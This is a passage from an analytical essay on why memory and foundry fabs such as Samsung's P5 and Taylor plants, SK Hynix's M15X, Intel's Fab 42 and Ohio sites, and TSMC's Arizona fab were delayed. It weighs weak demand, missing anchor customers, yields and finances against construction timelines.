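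Several articles can also rest on a single unnamed source. TrendForce's *Samsung Semiconductor Halts Construction of Pyeongtaek Plant 5* (2024) relayed stories from TechNews and SamMobile and reported that Samsung was giving priority to the foundry line at P4. Chiang and Chen reported the opposite that month. The memory tools and the DRAM line that followed suggest that Chiang and Chen were right.

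A table of construction times compiled from headlines could list P5's halt as five months or as more than two years. Contract disclosures are better evidence because they include an amount, a description of the work and usually an end date, but a contract can begin long before the main work or continue after a fab has opened. Samsung's annual spending figures are less useful. Samsung's *FY 2025 CAPEX Results* puts the year's chip investment at 47.5 trillion won and describes it as spending on process transitions and line upgrades, without mentioning P5.

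### P5 since the restart

In July 2026, workers were still putting up the frame of Samsung's fifth Pyeongtaek plant and installing its gas and chemical supply systems, according to a report in South Korea's Electronic Times (권, 2026, *삼성 평택 5공장, 10조+α 반도체 장비 발주 임박*). Samsung had chosen most of the tool suppliers for the first line and was selecting suppliers for later ones.

The contracts that followed show progress fairly clearly. Suppliers announced orders for cleanroom products in July, piping in September and electrical work in October. By December they were receiving orders for equipment that probably distributes chemicals to the tools, according to *삼성전자 평택 P5 '속도전'…건설 넘어 생산설비 발주 시동* (박, 2026), a report on the Korean news site iNews24. Park (2026) reported in *EXA E&C, Inc Wins 89 Billion Won Contract for Samsung Electronics' P5 Project* that a water-treatment contract for the first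 line runs to the end of October 2027.

Samsung has discussed moving the arrival of the main tools from July or August 2027 to May or June. It also offered to take delivery as early as the first quarter and store the tools elsewhere until the building is ready, according to Eastmoney's *抢抓AI存储需求！三星加快建设P5晶圆厂 设备进厂提前至明年Q2* (2026), a Chinese summary of Korean reports. The production target is still 2028, late in the year according to BoreCraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*, a blog post that draws on the Seoul Economic Daily.

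It is less clear how much Samsung has committed to buying. In July, 권 expected purchase orders to start once Samsung had finished choosing suppliers. In December, 박 expected orders for the main tools to begin in earnest only in April or May 2027, which would be very late for machines due a few weeks later. Perhaps Samsung has reserved places in the suppliers' queues without signing final orders.

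Samsung has kept some freedom to slow down. It told investors in October 2026 that it expected memory to remain in short supply in 2028 but would still time tool deliveries to demand, 박 reported. This follows its Shell-First policy, and Cleanroom Technology's *CK Solution wins $22m contract for Samsung P5 semiconductor project* links the earlier start on P5's cleanroom to that policy. The policy did not protect P4's foundry cleanroom in 2024, but Samsung is now applying it at a site where it expects to sell everything it can make.

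If P5 is delayed again, the cause may be a shortage of parts for chipmaking tools rather than weak demand. Industry sources cited by Eastmoney say delivery times for some key parts have more than doubled, and one Korean equipment official expected the shortage to affect both Samsung and SK Hynix. More customers would not end the shortage and might well make it worse.

The halt was probably expensive. If Samsung had started building P5's main structure in 2024 and built it about as fast as P3, the fab would have started production in 2026. The price of ordinary DRAM more than doubled in the year to February 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily. P5 is larger than P3 and might have taken longer, but Samsung would still have had a good chance to open it during the shortage.

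### SK Hynix's M15X

SK Hynix stopped work on a plant in the same downturn but resumed much sooner. It announced the plant, M15X, at Cheongju in central South Korea, in September 2022, when prices were already falling. The company planned to build through the slump and finish the building in early 2025 because it expected the market to recover slowly from 2024 and rebound in 2025, a forecast that turned out to be roughly right.

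SK Hynix began building the plant in October 2022 but stopped around April 2023, when prices were still falling and the company was losing money heavily. In April 2024 it announced that it would resume construction immediately and make DRAM there, mainly because of HBM. It planned to finish construction in November 2025 and put the cost of the building at 5.3 trillion won. In October 2025 it opened the cleanroom ahead of schedule and began installing tools.

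The halt lasted about a year, but the cleanroom opened only about eight months later than originally planned, because crews needed roughly 24 months of active work instead of the roughly 28 that SK Hynix had first allowed.

M15X restarted about 19 months before P5. Both companies make memory and had faced the same fall in prices, so an industry-wide price index would not have predicted the difference. SK Hynix was the leading supplier of HBM and could count on selling more of it, which is presumably the main reason it moved first.

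### Intel's Fab 42

Intel left a finished building empty a decade earlier. In February 2011 it announced Fab 42, an investment of more than $5 billion in Chandler, Arizona, and it started construction that year. The building was nearly complete by the end of 2013. By then, sales of personal computers were falling, and Intel's other fabs had enough capacity to make its newest processors. In January 2014 the company said it would leave Fab 42 empty for now and keep it for a later technology.

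Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, announced in February 2017 that the company would spend another $7 billion to complete Fab 42, which he expected to take three to four years. In October 2020 Intel said that the fab was fully operational. The project's recorded lead time would be more than nine years, although for about three of them Intel was not equipping the building.

The remaining work took up to 44 months, longer than installing tools normally takes in a fab that already has its shell. Intel intended Fab 42 for its 7-nanometre process, which was not ready, and eventually opened it with the 10-nanometre process, which had run years late. Intel had little reason to install tools before it had a working process to run on them. Weak demand caused the first delay at Fab 42, but technical trouble probably contributed a good deal to the slow finish.

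The approximate division between work and waiting at the three sites is as follows:

| Fab | Active work before the halt | Halt | Active work after the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung P5 | Up to 13 months | 21 months | 18–19 months to first tools, 26–37 to production (both planned) |
| SK Hynix M15X | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months to first tools |
| Intel Fab 42 | 30 months | 37 months | Up to 44 months to full operation |

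The range for P5's production date is wide because Samsung has named only the year. At M15X and P5, the time from restart to first tools is about a year and a half. Adding the work done before the halt gives 24 months for M15X and 19 to 32 for P5. P3, which Samsung built without a long halt, took 17 to 28 months from groundbreaking to first tools, depending on when in 2020 it broke ground. On these rough figures, M15X needed about as much active work as P3, and P5 may too.

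## Foundry plants without an anchor customer

A foundry has nothing to make until a customer provides a design, whereas a memory maker in a slump can keep its fab running and store chips that many customers can use later. In 2025 Samsung had a nearly finished fab in Taylor, Texas, but no large customer for it, and Intel warned that it might drop its next process node for lack of a large customer. In both cases customers may have stayed away partly because they doubted the manufacturing process.

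### Why a foundry cannot build up stock

A company that wants a foundry to make its chip starts with a process design kit, a set of files describing what the foundry's process can print and how its transistors behave. It also needs standard circuit blocks adapted to that process, and it usually wants to see test chips. It then hands over the finished design for manufacturing, a step called tape-out. According to Nam (2026), in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, the foundry next makes photomasks (the templates for printing the circuit), uses them to produce engineering samples, and starts mass production only after the samples pass the customer's qualification tests.

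A finished chip design fits one foundry's process. Tesla wanted both Samsung and TSMC to make its AI5 chip. Elon Musk said in April 2026 that the two versions would differ slightly because the companies turn designs into physical form differently. Nam reported that Samsung then had to adapt the design to its process, and that its version reached tape-out around July.

The whole sequence takes years. For example, Tan and Zinsner (2026) set out Intel's schedule for its 14A process in July, in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*. Intel had finished version 0.5 of the design kit and expected version 0.9 in October 2026. It planned to begin risk production, meaning early wafers from a process not yet fully qualified, in the second half of 2027, and high-volume production in 2028. A customer that waited for the October kit before starting its design would probably wait about two years for chips in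 quantity.

A foundry that equips a fab before it has customers can also end up with the wrong tools. Owners choose tools for a particular node, and although many scanners can serve more than one, a newer kind of transistor needs different etching and coating steps and different numbers of each machine. If customers want a newer node by the time the fab is ready, the owner has to replace part of the line or find buyers who still want the older one. This risk is a reason to leave a cleanroom empty, though a much weaker one for memory, where the same company decides what to make and how to make it.

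### How customers commit

A customer's interest is worth little to a foundry until the customer commits money. TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026) lists eight large companies said to be evaluating Intel's 14A process in September 2026, but a company can evaluate a process and then choose another foundry. Starting a design is a bigger step, because the customer pays its engineers for work that it cannot easily move to another foundry.

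Only a volume agreement removes most of the foundry's risk. In it, the customer promises to buy a certain number of wafers each year, and the foundry reserves the capacity. Some agreements make the customer pay for a minimum quantity even if it takes less. Suppose a customer reserves 100,000 wafers a year at $15,000 each and guarantees 80 per cent of them. The foundry expects $1.5 billion a year and can compare the guaranteed $1.2 billion with the cost of the tools.

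A customer can also pay in advance. The foundry spends the money on tools and usually deducts it from the customer's later bills. The foundry then has to raise less money itself, and the customer has a strong reason to stay, so the foundry can order tools when demand is less certain.

Buyers offer more when chips are scarce. EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (December 2026) linked to a late-November report that Musk had offered to commit to long-term purchases of Samsung's memory chips and to help finance new factories. Samsung turned down both offers, according to a portfolio manager at the investment company Capital Group. A year and a half earlier, Samsung could not find a large customer for a foundry that was almost built.

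### Samsung's empty fab in Taylor

Samsung announced the Taylor fab in November 2021, during a chip shortage. It planned to begin construction in the first half of 2022 and mass production in the second half of 2024. It estimated the total cost, including equipment, at $17 billion. Construction began in 2022.

The production date first slipped in December 2023. Choi Si-young, the head of Samsung's foundry business, told an industry conference that mass production would start in 2025, according to The Star's *Samsung delays production at new US factory to 2025, Daily says* (2023). Design & Reuse reported that Choi still expected a first wafer from Taylor in the second half of 2024. Observers attributed the delay to slow progress on American subsidies, permit problems and doubts about the economic recovery, and none of them seems to have blamed the manufacturing process.

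By mid-2024 the opening date was 2026, and Samsung was considering whether to equip the fab for 2-nanometre chips instead of the 4-nanometre ones it had planned. TechPowerUp reported that July that Samsung was holding back equipment orders while it decided. In September it reported that Samsung was temporarily withdrawing staff from Taylor because too few of its 2-nanometre chips worked. Reuters gave another explanation that year, according to Engadget's *Samsung's Texas chip plant is reportedly delayed due to lack of customers*. It reported that Samsung had put off deliveries from ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography scanners, because it had no major customer for the fab.

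These explanations are compatible. A company cannot sensibly order all its tools until it knows which node it will run, and without customers it has little reason to decide quickly.

The lack of customers got the most attention in July 2025. *Samsung delaying completion of US chip plant due to lack of customers* (Nenni, 2025) reproduces the Nikkei Asia article that started the discussion. A source close to the project told the newspaper that work was late "because there are no customers" and that even if Samsung brought in equipment, it could do nothing with it. A supply-chain executive added that local demand was not very strong, that the nodes Samsung had planned years earlier no longer suited customers, and that refitting the plant would be expensive. Samsung said the project was going smoothly and the plant would open in 2026, but did not comment on whether it had trouble finding customers.

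Samsung still lacked an anchor customer for its 2-nanometre process, although TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Delays Texas Fab Launch Amid Client Shortage* (2025) notes that the company had already signed some South Korean firms and a Japanese designer of AI chips.

The production date moved as follows:

| When | Production expected | Process |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Second half of 2024 | 4-nanometre |
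| December 2023 | 2025 | 4-nanometre |
| July 2024 | 2026 | 4-nanometre, with 2-nanometre under study |
| July 2025 | 2026 | 2-nanometre added to the plan |
| December 2025 | Second half of 2026 | 2-nanometre |
| December 2026 | Early 2027 | 2-nanometre |

The South Korean publication The Elec was closer than Samsung. In April 2025 it gave an opening date of February 2027, Engadget reported.

### How complete the building was

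Construction of Samsung's Texas chip plant was 91.8 per cent complete in March, according to documents from the builder, Samsung C&T, but news reports differ on the year. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung delays $44 billion Texas chip fab* gives 2024, and SamMobile (2025) gives 2025.

The correct year is almost certainly 2025. Nikkei Asia, the source for both, wrote in July 2025 that construction was 91.8 per cent complete "as of March", which in a newspaper normally means the most recent March. It also reported that Samsung C&T, in a May 2025 regulatory filing, had moved the completion date from April 2024 to the end of October "this year". Tom's Hardware seems to have inferred the year from the original date of April 2024, since it says completion was due the following month.

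The building was 91.8 per cent complete eleven months after its original completion date. Had it reached that stage in March 2024, it would have been only slightly behind schedule, and the missing tools would have caused nearly all the delay. Samsung therefore either slowed construction as well or ran into trouble with it. According to Engadget, The Elec reported in April 2025 that contractors had left and that the workforce on site had fallen to a quarter of its original size. With so few people, the last 8 per cent could take a long time. Samsung appears to have slowed the work deliberately, since it did not intend to equip the cleanroom yet.

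The percentage also covers only the construction contract. The tools were still to come, so Samsung had probably spent well under half of what a working fab would cost.

### The Tesla contract

Samsung signed its anchor customer on 26 July 2025, about three weeks after the Nikkei Asia report. It disclosed the contract two days later without naming the buyer, then identified Tesla on 31 July. According to Samsung's *Single Sale and Supply Contract* (2025), the agreement is worth 22.76 trillion won (about $16.54 billion) and runs from 24 July 2025 to the end of 2033. It includes no advance payment. The value and period may change, and Samsung warned investors that the parties could alter or end the contract. Samsung is withholding the other main terms until the end of 2033, so outsiders do not know whether Tesla has to pay for wafers it decides not to take.

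The contract is large, but it would not fill the fab by itself. If deliveries run for the seven years from 2027 to 2033, it is worth an average of about $2.4 billion a year. As a rough illustration, if tools make up 70 per cent of a $17 billion fab, Samsung will write off $11.9 billion of equipment over five years, also about $2.4 billion a year. Tesla's payments would cover only that depreciation during those five years, leaving nothing for staff, materials or electricity.

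An anchor customer can still justify equipping a fab, because the owner can start with part of the line and has a better chance of selling the rest. Something like this seems to have happened at Taylor. Wang (2026), in *Samsung's Taylor fab reportedly fully booked before 2nm production begins*, reported in September that customers had taken all of the fab's capacity. EconoTimes reported that Samsung is also discussing 2-nanometre orders with AMD. It is hard to say how much of this Samsung owes to Tesla, because demand for AI chips was also rising quickly.

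### What moved at Taylor after the contract

By December 2025 Samsung was adding staff in Texas and reorganising production around Tesla's requirements, and it planned volume production for the second half of 2026, according to *Samsung boosts Texas staff and upgrades gear to hit 2026 targets* (NewMaxx, 2025), a summary of a DigiTimes report.

Samsung narrowly missed that target. *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026) reported in November that the company was still installing and testing tools, and expected trial runs across the fab in mid-to-late December and commercial production in 2027. *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (Free Press Journal, 2026), published the same month, gave the same dates and reported that the fab was expected to make Tesla's AI6 chip. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported that Samsung would start operating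 the fab by the end of the year and reach full-scale production in early 2027.

Farooqui (2026), in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*, wrote in September that production had already begun, which does not fit the other reports. Perhaps Samsung was running early wafers on the part of the line that was ready. The later reports are more specific, and all describe a fab that has yet to start regular operation.

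If the December trial runs go ahead, they will come about 17 months after the Tesla contract, which is quick for a fab whose building was unfinished when the customer signed. Samsung's second Taylor fab gives an idea of how much time the existing building saved. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to break ground on 2nd fab in Taylor*, reported in July that work would begin by the end of 2026 because of growing demand for advanced chips. EconoTimes reports that trial production there is due in 2029 and mass production in 2030, so trial runs would come at least two years after groundbreaking.

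Installing the tools earlier would not have let Samsung serve Tesla much sooner. Samsung's version of the AI5 design was ready for manufacturing only around July 2026, and it still had to go through sampling and qualification. Unless another customer had a product ready, a fully equipped fab would have had nothing to make for much of the year after the contract. The 17 months therefore include the time needed to get the customer's chip ready as well as the time needed to get the fab ready.

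Public money may also have influenced the schedule. TrendForce reported that the city of Taylor reduced its support for the project and made the rest conditional on Samsung installing a certain amount of equipment by the end of 2026. That would have given Samsung a reason to install some tools in 2026 even without Tesla, but probably not to fill the fab.

The first Taylor fab will have taken between four and a half and just over five years to go from the start of construction to full-scale production. Samsung planned on two to three. Full-scale production will come two to three years later than originally planned, and at least half of that delay falls after Samsung signed its customer in July 2025, while it was getting the fab ready. A database that counted only the time before the contract as waiting for demand would understate the effect of weak demand, because Samsung had put off the remaining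 work earlier.

### Intel's condition for 14A

Intel said in its July 2025 quarterly filing that it had been "unsuccessful to date" in winning any significant outside foundry customer, including for 18A, the process it had just brought into production, according to CRN's *Intel's Earnings Bombshell*. It also warned that it might "pause or discontinue" its next process, 14A, and that process's successors if it failed to win a significant outside customer for 14A and to meet the milestones such customers set, PC Gamer reported.

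On the earnings call, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said Intel could earn a reasonable return on nodes up to and including 18A by making only its own processors. The equipment for 14A costs more, so Intel would need both its own products and a meaningful outside customer, and Tan would invest only once he was confident of the returns, according to Futurum Group's *Intel Q2 FY 2025 Results Beat on Revenue*. The reasoning behind the tool-ordering threshold is similar, but Tan was deciding whether to have a node at all, and a company that drops a node cannot easily come back to it when demand returns.

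By the following summer, Intel had dropped the condition or at least no longer needed to apply it. In the April 2026 *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, Tan and Zinsner (2026) said that customers were still evaluating 14A and that Intel expected their first design commitments between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027. In July, they announced that Intel had decided in the second quarter to "fully commit" to high-volume production on 14A in 2028, citing encouraging progress with outside customers and greater demand for Intel's own products. They did not name an outside customer for 14A.

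Intel's own products were probably the more important reason. The risk production planned for 2027 is for those products, and Intel was already selling all the processors it could make. In the second quarter of 2026, outside customers brought in $293 million of its $5.8 billion foundry revenue, or about 5 per cent. *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) also attributes the commitment to demand for Intel's processors. Tan had wanted an outside customer because Intel's own sales looked too small to pay for the node, but once those sales grew enough, Intel could be its own anchor customer.

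Tan and Zinsner told investors that Intel was "aggressively locking in" tool orders and speeding up cleanroom work, and that it expected to invest significantly more in 2027 than in 2026. The schedule for Intel's Ohio fabs has also depended on customers, but that case is more complicated.

Intel did later sign its first outside customer for the older process, 18A, which Tan announced in November 2026 without naming the company. According to *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026), Intel's technology chief, Pushkar Ranade, clarified that the customer had signed up for 18A-P, an improved version. Intel had begun risk production of 18A-P in the second quarter, so it had working wafers to show before the customer signed.

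### When a missing customer is a technical failure

The main objection to attributing the Taylor plant's delay to weak demand is that customers may have stayed away because Samsung's process worked badly, which would mean the missing demand had a technical cause.

The usual measure of how well a process works is yield, the share of chips that work. Take an illustrative wafer that costs $20,000 to make and holds 300 chips:

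| Yield | Working chips | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 45 | $444 |
| 60% | 180 | $111 |
| 80% | 240 | $83 |

At a yield of 60 per cent, the foundry can compete with a rival at 80 per cent by accepting a lower profit. At 15 per cent, it would have to sell the chips for a fraction of what they cost to make. Even with that discount, it would need more than five times as many wafers as the rival to deliver the same number of chips.

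In September 2024 TechPowerUp put Samsung's yields at around 50 per cent for processes below 3 nanometres, but at only 10 to 20 per cent for gate-all-around, a newer transistor design. The 2-nanometre process uses that design, so Taylor's customers would probably have faced yields closer to the lower figure. Joanne Chiao, an analyst at TrendForce, told Nikkei Asia that Samsung's foundry business had suffered from unstable yields and had lost orders, though yields had since improved.

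TSMC's experience supports the objection even more strongly. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC's Arizona fab had Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google as customers, and Tom's Hardware described its capacity as sold out through 2027. Buyers were willing to pay for advanced chips from an American fab, but not from Samsung, which had 7.7 per cent of the foundry market in early 2025 against TSMC's 67.6 per cent.

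Poor yields at 2 nanometres do not explain the first delay, because in 2023 Samsung still planned to make 4-nanometre chips at Taylor, using a process it runs on other lines. If a large customer had wanted those chips from Texas, Samsung could probably have equipped the fab and opened it not long after the original date. Samsung may have lacked such a customer because of its reputation or because the market was weak, but in either case willing buyers would have removed most of the delay. Chiao also blamed American restrictions on making advanced chips for China, which lost Samsung orders regardless of how well its process worked.

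The change to 2 nanometres makes the following year's delay harder to classify. Samsung chose the newer process because customers preferred it, but then could not make it work well enough to sell. A customer who ordered 2-nanometre chips in September 2024 would have had to wait for yields to improve. From then until the Tesla contract, both a lack of customers and poor yields delayed the plant, and there is too little evidence to say with confidence how much each contributed.

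Leaving the fab empty made it cheaper for Samsung to change its plans. If it had installed 4-nanometre tools in 2023 and 2024, it would have had to replace some of them before it could make Tesla's chips. The tools might not have been wasted, though. The supply-chain executive who thought in 2025 that the planned node no longer suited customers was right at the time, but demand had recovered by the following year. EconoTimes reported that Samsung's existing 4-nanometre lines were almost fully used by December 2026, partly because its newest high-bandwidth memory sits on a 4-nanometre base chip.

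Tesla's timing is also evidence against a purely technical explanation. It signed in July 2025, a year before Nam reported that the market assumed Samsung's 2-nanometre yield had passed 60 per cent. When a customer signs, it only needs to believe that the yield will be good by the time its chips are made, at least a year and a half later. Tesla took that risk while others waited, although it also placed AI5 with TSMC and so had another source if Samsung failed. The fab's future could still depend on yields. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, argues that Samsung has to achieve competitive yields at Taylor to turn its large orders into a lasting recovery, and names Broadcom among the customers it might still win.

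For Intel, the technical explanation is stronger. Intel told investors in July 2025 that it would be better placed to attract customers to 18A once its own products were in high-volume production on it, according to AllMind's *INTC Q2 2025 Earnings Call*. On 14A, it was still working on the design kits, basic circuit blocks and test chips that a customer needs, so no customer could have finished a 14A design that summer, however strong the demand. The first 18A-P customer signed after 18A yields had improved and Intel had shipped several products made on it, as one would expect if customers had been waiting for proof.

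Wccftech gave a different reason in 2025, saying that 18A was making decent progress but the market remained committed to TSMC. This is hard to rule out because the market changed at about the same time as Intel's yields. By July 2026 Tan was describing one of the most severe supply shortages in the industry's history, and a company that cannot get enough wafers from TSMC has a reason to try Intel even if it has doubts. 14A was also progressing well, with Intel's finance chief saying in August that defects were falling at a rate the company had not seen since its 22-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. Either the shortage or Intel's technical progress could have brought the customers in.

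The shortage matters because it lowers the yield a foundry needs to attract customers. In the illustrative table, a chip from the 60 per cent process costs $28 more than one from the 80 per cent process. A buyer who can choose will take the cheaper chip, leaving the weaker foundry's fab empty. If the better foundry is sold out, the extra $28 is worth paying for a chip the buyer could not otherwise get. A moderately poor yield can therefore keep a fab closed in an ordinary market even though the fab could produce chips, and strong enough demand would remove that delay. Buyers might still pay for chips from a process with a 15 per cent yield, but the fab would make only a quarter as many as at 60 per cent until its engineers fixed the process.

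## Delays with several causes: Intel in Ohio and TSMC in Arizona

Intel announced in January 2022 that it would build two fabs near Columbus, Ohio, and open the first in 2025. It now expects to open that fab in 2030 or 2031. The company has mostly blamed the market, but it was also losing money and waiting for federal subsidies. TSMC postponed one fab at its site in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2023 because it could not find enough skilled workers. Six months later, TSMC postponed the neighboring fab, mainly for other reasons.

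### Intel's dates for Ohio

Intel broke ground in Ohio in September 2022, according to Shipkowski (2025), *Intel was set to open a multibillion-dollar Ohio semiconductor plant in 2025*. The two fabs were to cost $28 billion and contain 600,000 square feet of cleanroom, according to ENR's *Intel Delays Completion of First Ohio Plant to 2030*.

Intel first pushed back the opening date of its Ohio project in early 2024. ENR gives the new target as 2027, while Intel gave Ohio officials a range of 2027 to 2028. In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel was delaying the project because the chip market was slow and federal money was slow to arrive. Intel did not have a final subsidy agreement until that November.

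Naga Chandrasekaran, who ran Intel's foundry manufacturing, announced the longer delay in a message to Ohio employees on 28 February 2025. Intel's *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025) reproduces the message. Chandrasekaran wrote that Intel had to align the start of production with "the needs of our business and broader market demand". Construction would continue at a slower pace, but Intel would keep "the flexibility to accelerate work and the start of operations" if customers wanted the chips. Chandrasekaran did not mention any trouble with construction, labour or equipment in the message.

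| When | First Ohio fab to open | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 2025 | |
| Early 2024 | 2027 or 2028 | Slow chip market, slow federal money |
| February 2025 | 2030 or 2031 | Business needs and market demand |
| July 2025 | No new date, but slower work | Keeping spending in line with demand |
| October 2026 | 2030 or 2031 | |

Intel was pacing construction in Ohio and had probably started some time before it said so. Crews finished the basement level of the first fab only in the last quarter of 2024, more than two years after groundbreaking. Samsung took about the same time to build its P3 fab at Pyeongtaek and start moving tools in.

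Intel also said that crews had worked more than 6.4 million hours in Ohio by January 2025. That is equivalent to about 1,400 people working full time for 28 months. The estimated 15,000 to 20,000 workers a day at Samsung's P5 site could work that many hours in two to three months. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because P5 was at a busier stage and digging foundations takes fewer people than fitting out a building. Even so, 1,400 is a small crew for two leading-edge fabs that were originally meant to be nearly finished by then.

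ENR reports that Intel had spent $3.7 billion, or 13 per cent of the planned total, by the end of 2024. It had therefore slowed down before the expensive part of the project, as the theory of staged investment predicts.

Perhaps a year of Intel's delay in Ohio comes from an optimistic original date, and most of the rest looks like Intel's choice. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. At that speed, a fab started in September 2022 would have opened in spring 2026. If Intel had started again from bare ground in March 2025 and matched TSMC's speed, it could have opened the fab in autumn 2028. Intel already had a basement in March 2025, yet it planned to open the fab in 2030 or 2031.

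### Weak demand and a shortage of money

Intel lost $18.8 billion in 2024, much of it from accounting write-downs. In August of that year it announced that it would cut about 15,000 jobs, stop paying its dividend and reduce its 2024 investment by more than 20 per cent. Its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, left in December. In April 2025 Intel again lowered its planned investment for the year, from $20 billion to $18 billion.

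Intel was also withdrawing from projects in Europe. It had planned two fabs at Magdeburg, Germany, for about €30 billion, and a plant near Wrocław, Poland, to assemble and test chips. In September 2024 it paused both projects for about two years, citing expected demand. Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in March 2025, cancelled them that July and said Intel would further slow construction in Ohio to keep its spending in line with demand.

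A company may put off a fab it expects to be profitable because it can't afford to build it. Such a delay is neither demand-driven nor technical, as defined here, because the buyers exist and the builders can work. Shipkowski lists financial concerns and Gelsinger's departure among the causes of the Ohio delay, and the figures support the financial explanation. Intel still had about $24 billion to spend in Ohio at the start of 2025. Spread over three years, that would have been $8 billion a year, close to half of the reduced budget, though federal subsidies would have covered a small part.

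Still, weak demand is the better explanation. Intel had money for capacity it expected to use soon. It carried on in Arizona, where it was making chips on its 18A process at high volume by late 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31*. In 2024 it also took a charge of about $3 billion, mostly for equipment used on an older process, after comparing its capacity with expected demand. Since Intel was writing down tools it already owned, it had little reason to hurry a building for more of them.

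The shortage of money was partly a result of weak sales. Intel had been losing processor sales to rivals and had almost no outside customers for its foundry, partly because potential customers doubted its manufacturing processes. Technical trouble therefore contributed to the delay in Ohio even though nothing had gone wrong at the site.

Subsidies may have limited how long Intel could wait. ENR reports that the Biden administration wanted the projects it supported to begin production by 2030, and Intel's revised schedule had the first Ohio fab finished that year. Shipkowski reports that at least $1.5 billion of Intel's federal award was meant for Ohio. That may be why Intel slowed the Ohio project instead of cancelling it, as it did its project in Germany.

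### Ohio during the 2026 shortage

By mid-2026, Intel had more demand than it could meet. In July, *Intel says supply, not demand, is its ceiling* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the company expected to be short of chips through the fourth quarter. In *Intel CEO* (Kovar, 2026), Tan says demand was outpacing supply even though supply was growing.

The shortage continued into the autumn. Intel's revenue from data-centre and AI products rose 78 per cent in the third quarter to $7.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Martin's *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand* (2026) reports that Tan was nevertheless "disappointed" that the company could not meet demand. Money was less of a constraint than it had been. Intel made a profit of $3.3 billion in the quarter and had already raised its planned investment for the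 year.

Intel had said it might accelerate construction in Ohio under these conditions, and there was some sign that work was speeding up. *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the company was paying bonuses for overtime. In October, crews installed a major structural truss, according to EconoTimes. But the first fab was still due to open in 2030 or 2031, the same as in February 2025.

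One explanation is that Intel is still cautious. In the same month as Hess, Vugrincic (2026) reported in *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* that Intel called the site a "critical part" of its long-term plans but was continuing to adjust its schedule to customer demand. Current demand is uneven and may not last until 2030. Intel's revenue from personal computers and related products fell 5 per cent in the third quarter. Martin (2026) reports in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* that Intel warns the PC slowdown will last at least through the first half of 2027, because a shortage of memory chips is holding back sales. The company forecast lower total revenue for the fourth quarter than for the third.

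Intel can also add capacity more quickly in Arizona than in Ohio. In October 2026 it began installing tools in the finished shell of Fab 62, in Arizona, and it expects mass production there by late 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. Intel broke ground on Fab 62 in September 2021 and originally planned to open it in 2024, so this fab is also about four years late. Intel is equipping Fab 62 before speeding up work in Ohio, much as Samsung filled P4 before returning to P5.

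The other explanation is that Intel can no longer bring the Ohio date forward by much. SK Hynix took 18 months from restarting M15X to its first tools, and Samsung took up to 28 months from groundbreaking to first tools at P3. At those speeds, if Intel had decided in October 2026 to build as fast as it could, the Ohio building would be ready for tools roughly between April 2028 and February 2029.

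The opening date then depends on how long it takes to install the tools and start production. Intel has allowed about 26 months for this at Fab 62, while TSMC plans to take roughly a year at its second Arizona fab.

| Installation speed | First Ohio fab could open |
|---|---|
| About 12 months, as TSMC plans in Arizona | April 2029 to February 2030 |
| About 26 months, as Intel plans at Fab 62 | June 2030 to April 2031 |

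If Intel began an all-out effort in Ohio in October 2026 and worked at its own planned speed, it would finish at about the date it has already announced. To finish a year or more earlier, it would have to install tools as fast as TSMC. These estimates are rough. The Ohio foundations are already built, which would make the work faster than at P3, but American crews have usually been slower than Korean ones.

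The overtime bonuses also fit the idea that little spare time is left, because an owner that saw no benefit in finishing sooner would not pay extra for overtime. But Hess describes the bonuses as part of an effort to finish both fabs by 2031, the date Intel gave before it slowed the work a second time. Intel may now be paying to make up time it gave up in 2025 to save money.

The unchanged date is therefore weak evidence that Intel still doubts demand, because it mostly reflects decisions made in 2024 and 2025. Intel probably remains somewhat cautious, since a company desperate for the Ohio fab would try to install its tools in much less than 26 months. But the option to accelerate that Chandrasekaran described was always less useful than it sounded. Intel could speed up only the remaining work, and the building was still years from being ready for tools when the shortage came.

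### TSMC's first Arizona fab

TSMC started building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and planned to open it in 2024. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that production on the 4-nanometre process would slip to 2025. According to the transcript, *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), Liu said the company was starting to install its most advanced equipment and could not find enough workers with the specialised skills to do it. He said TSMC was sending experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local people.

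TSMC announced this delay during a slump. On the same call, it forecast that its revenue would fall by about 10 per cent in 2023 and said that it was tightening its investment where appropriate. It expected to spend close to the bottom of its planned range of $32–36 billion, and eventually spent $30.4 billion. It also had spare capacity in Taiwan on closely related processes. In early 2024, according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, it was planning to convert some of its 5-nanometre capacity to 3-nanometre chips. The 4-nanometre process belongs to the same family as the 5-nanometre one, so TSMC probably lost few sales by starting late in Arizona. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that the company didn't much mind the delay and that the shortage of workers was a convenient explanation for it.

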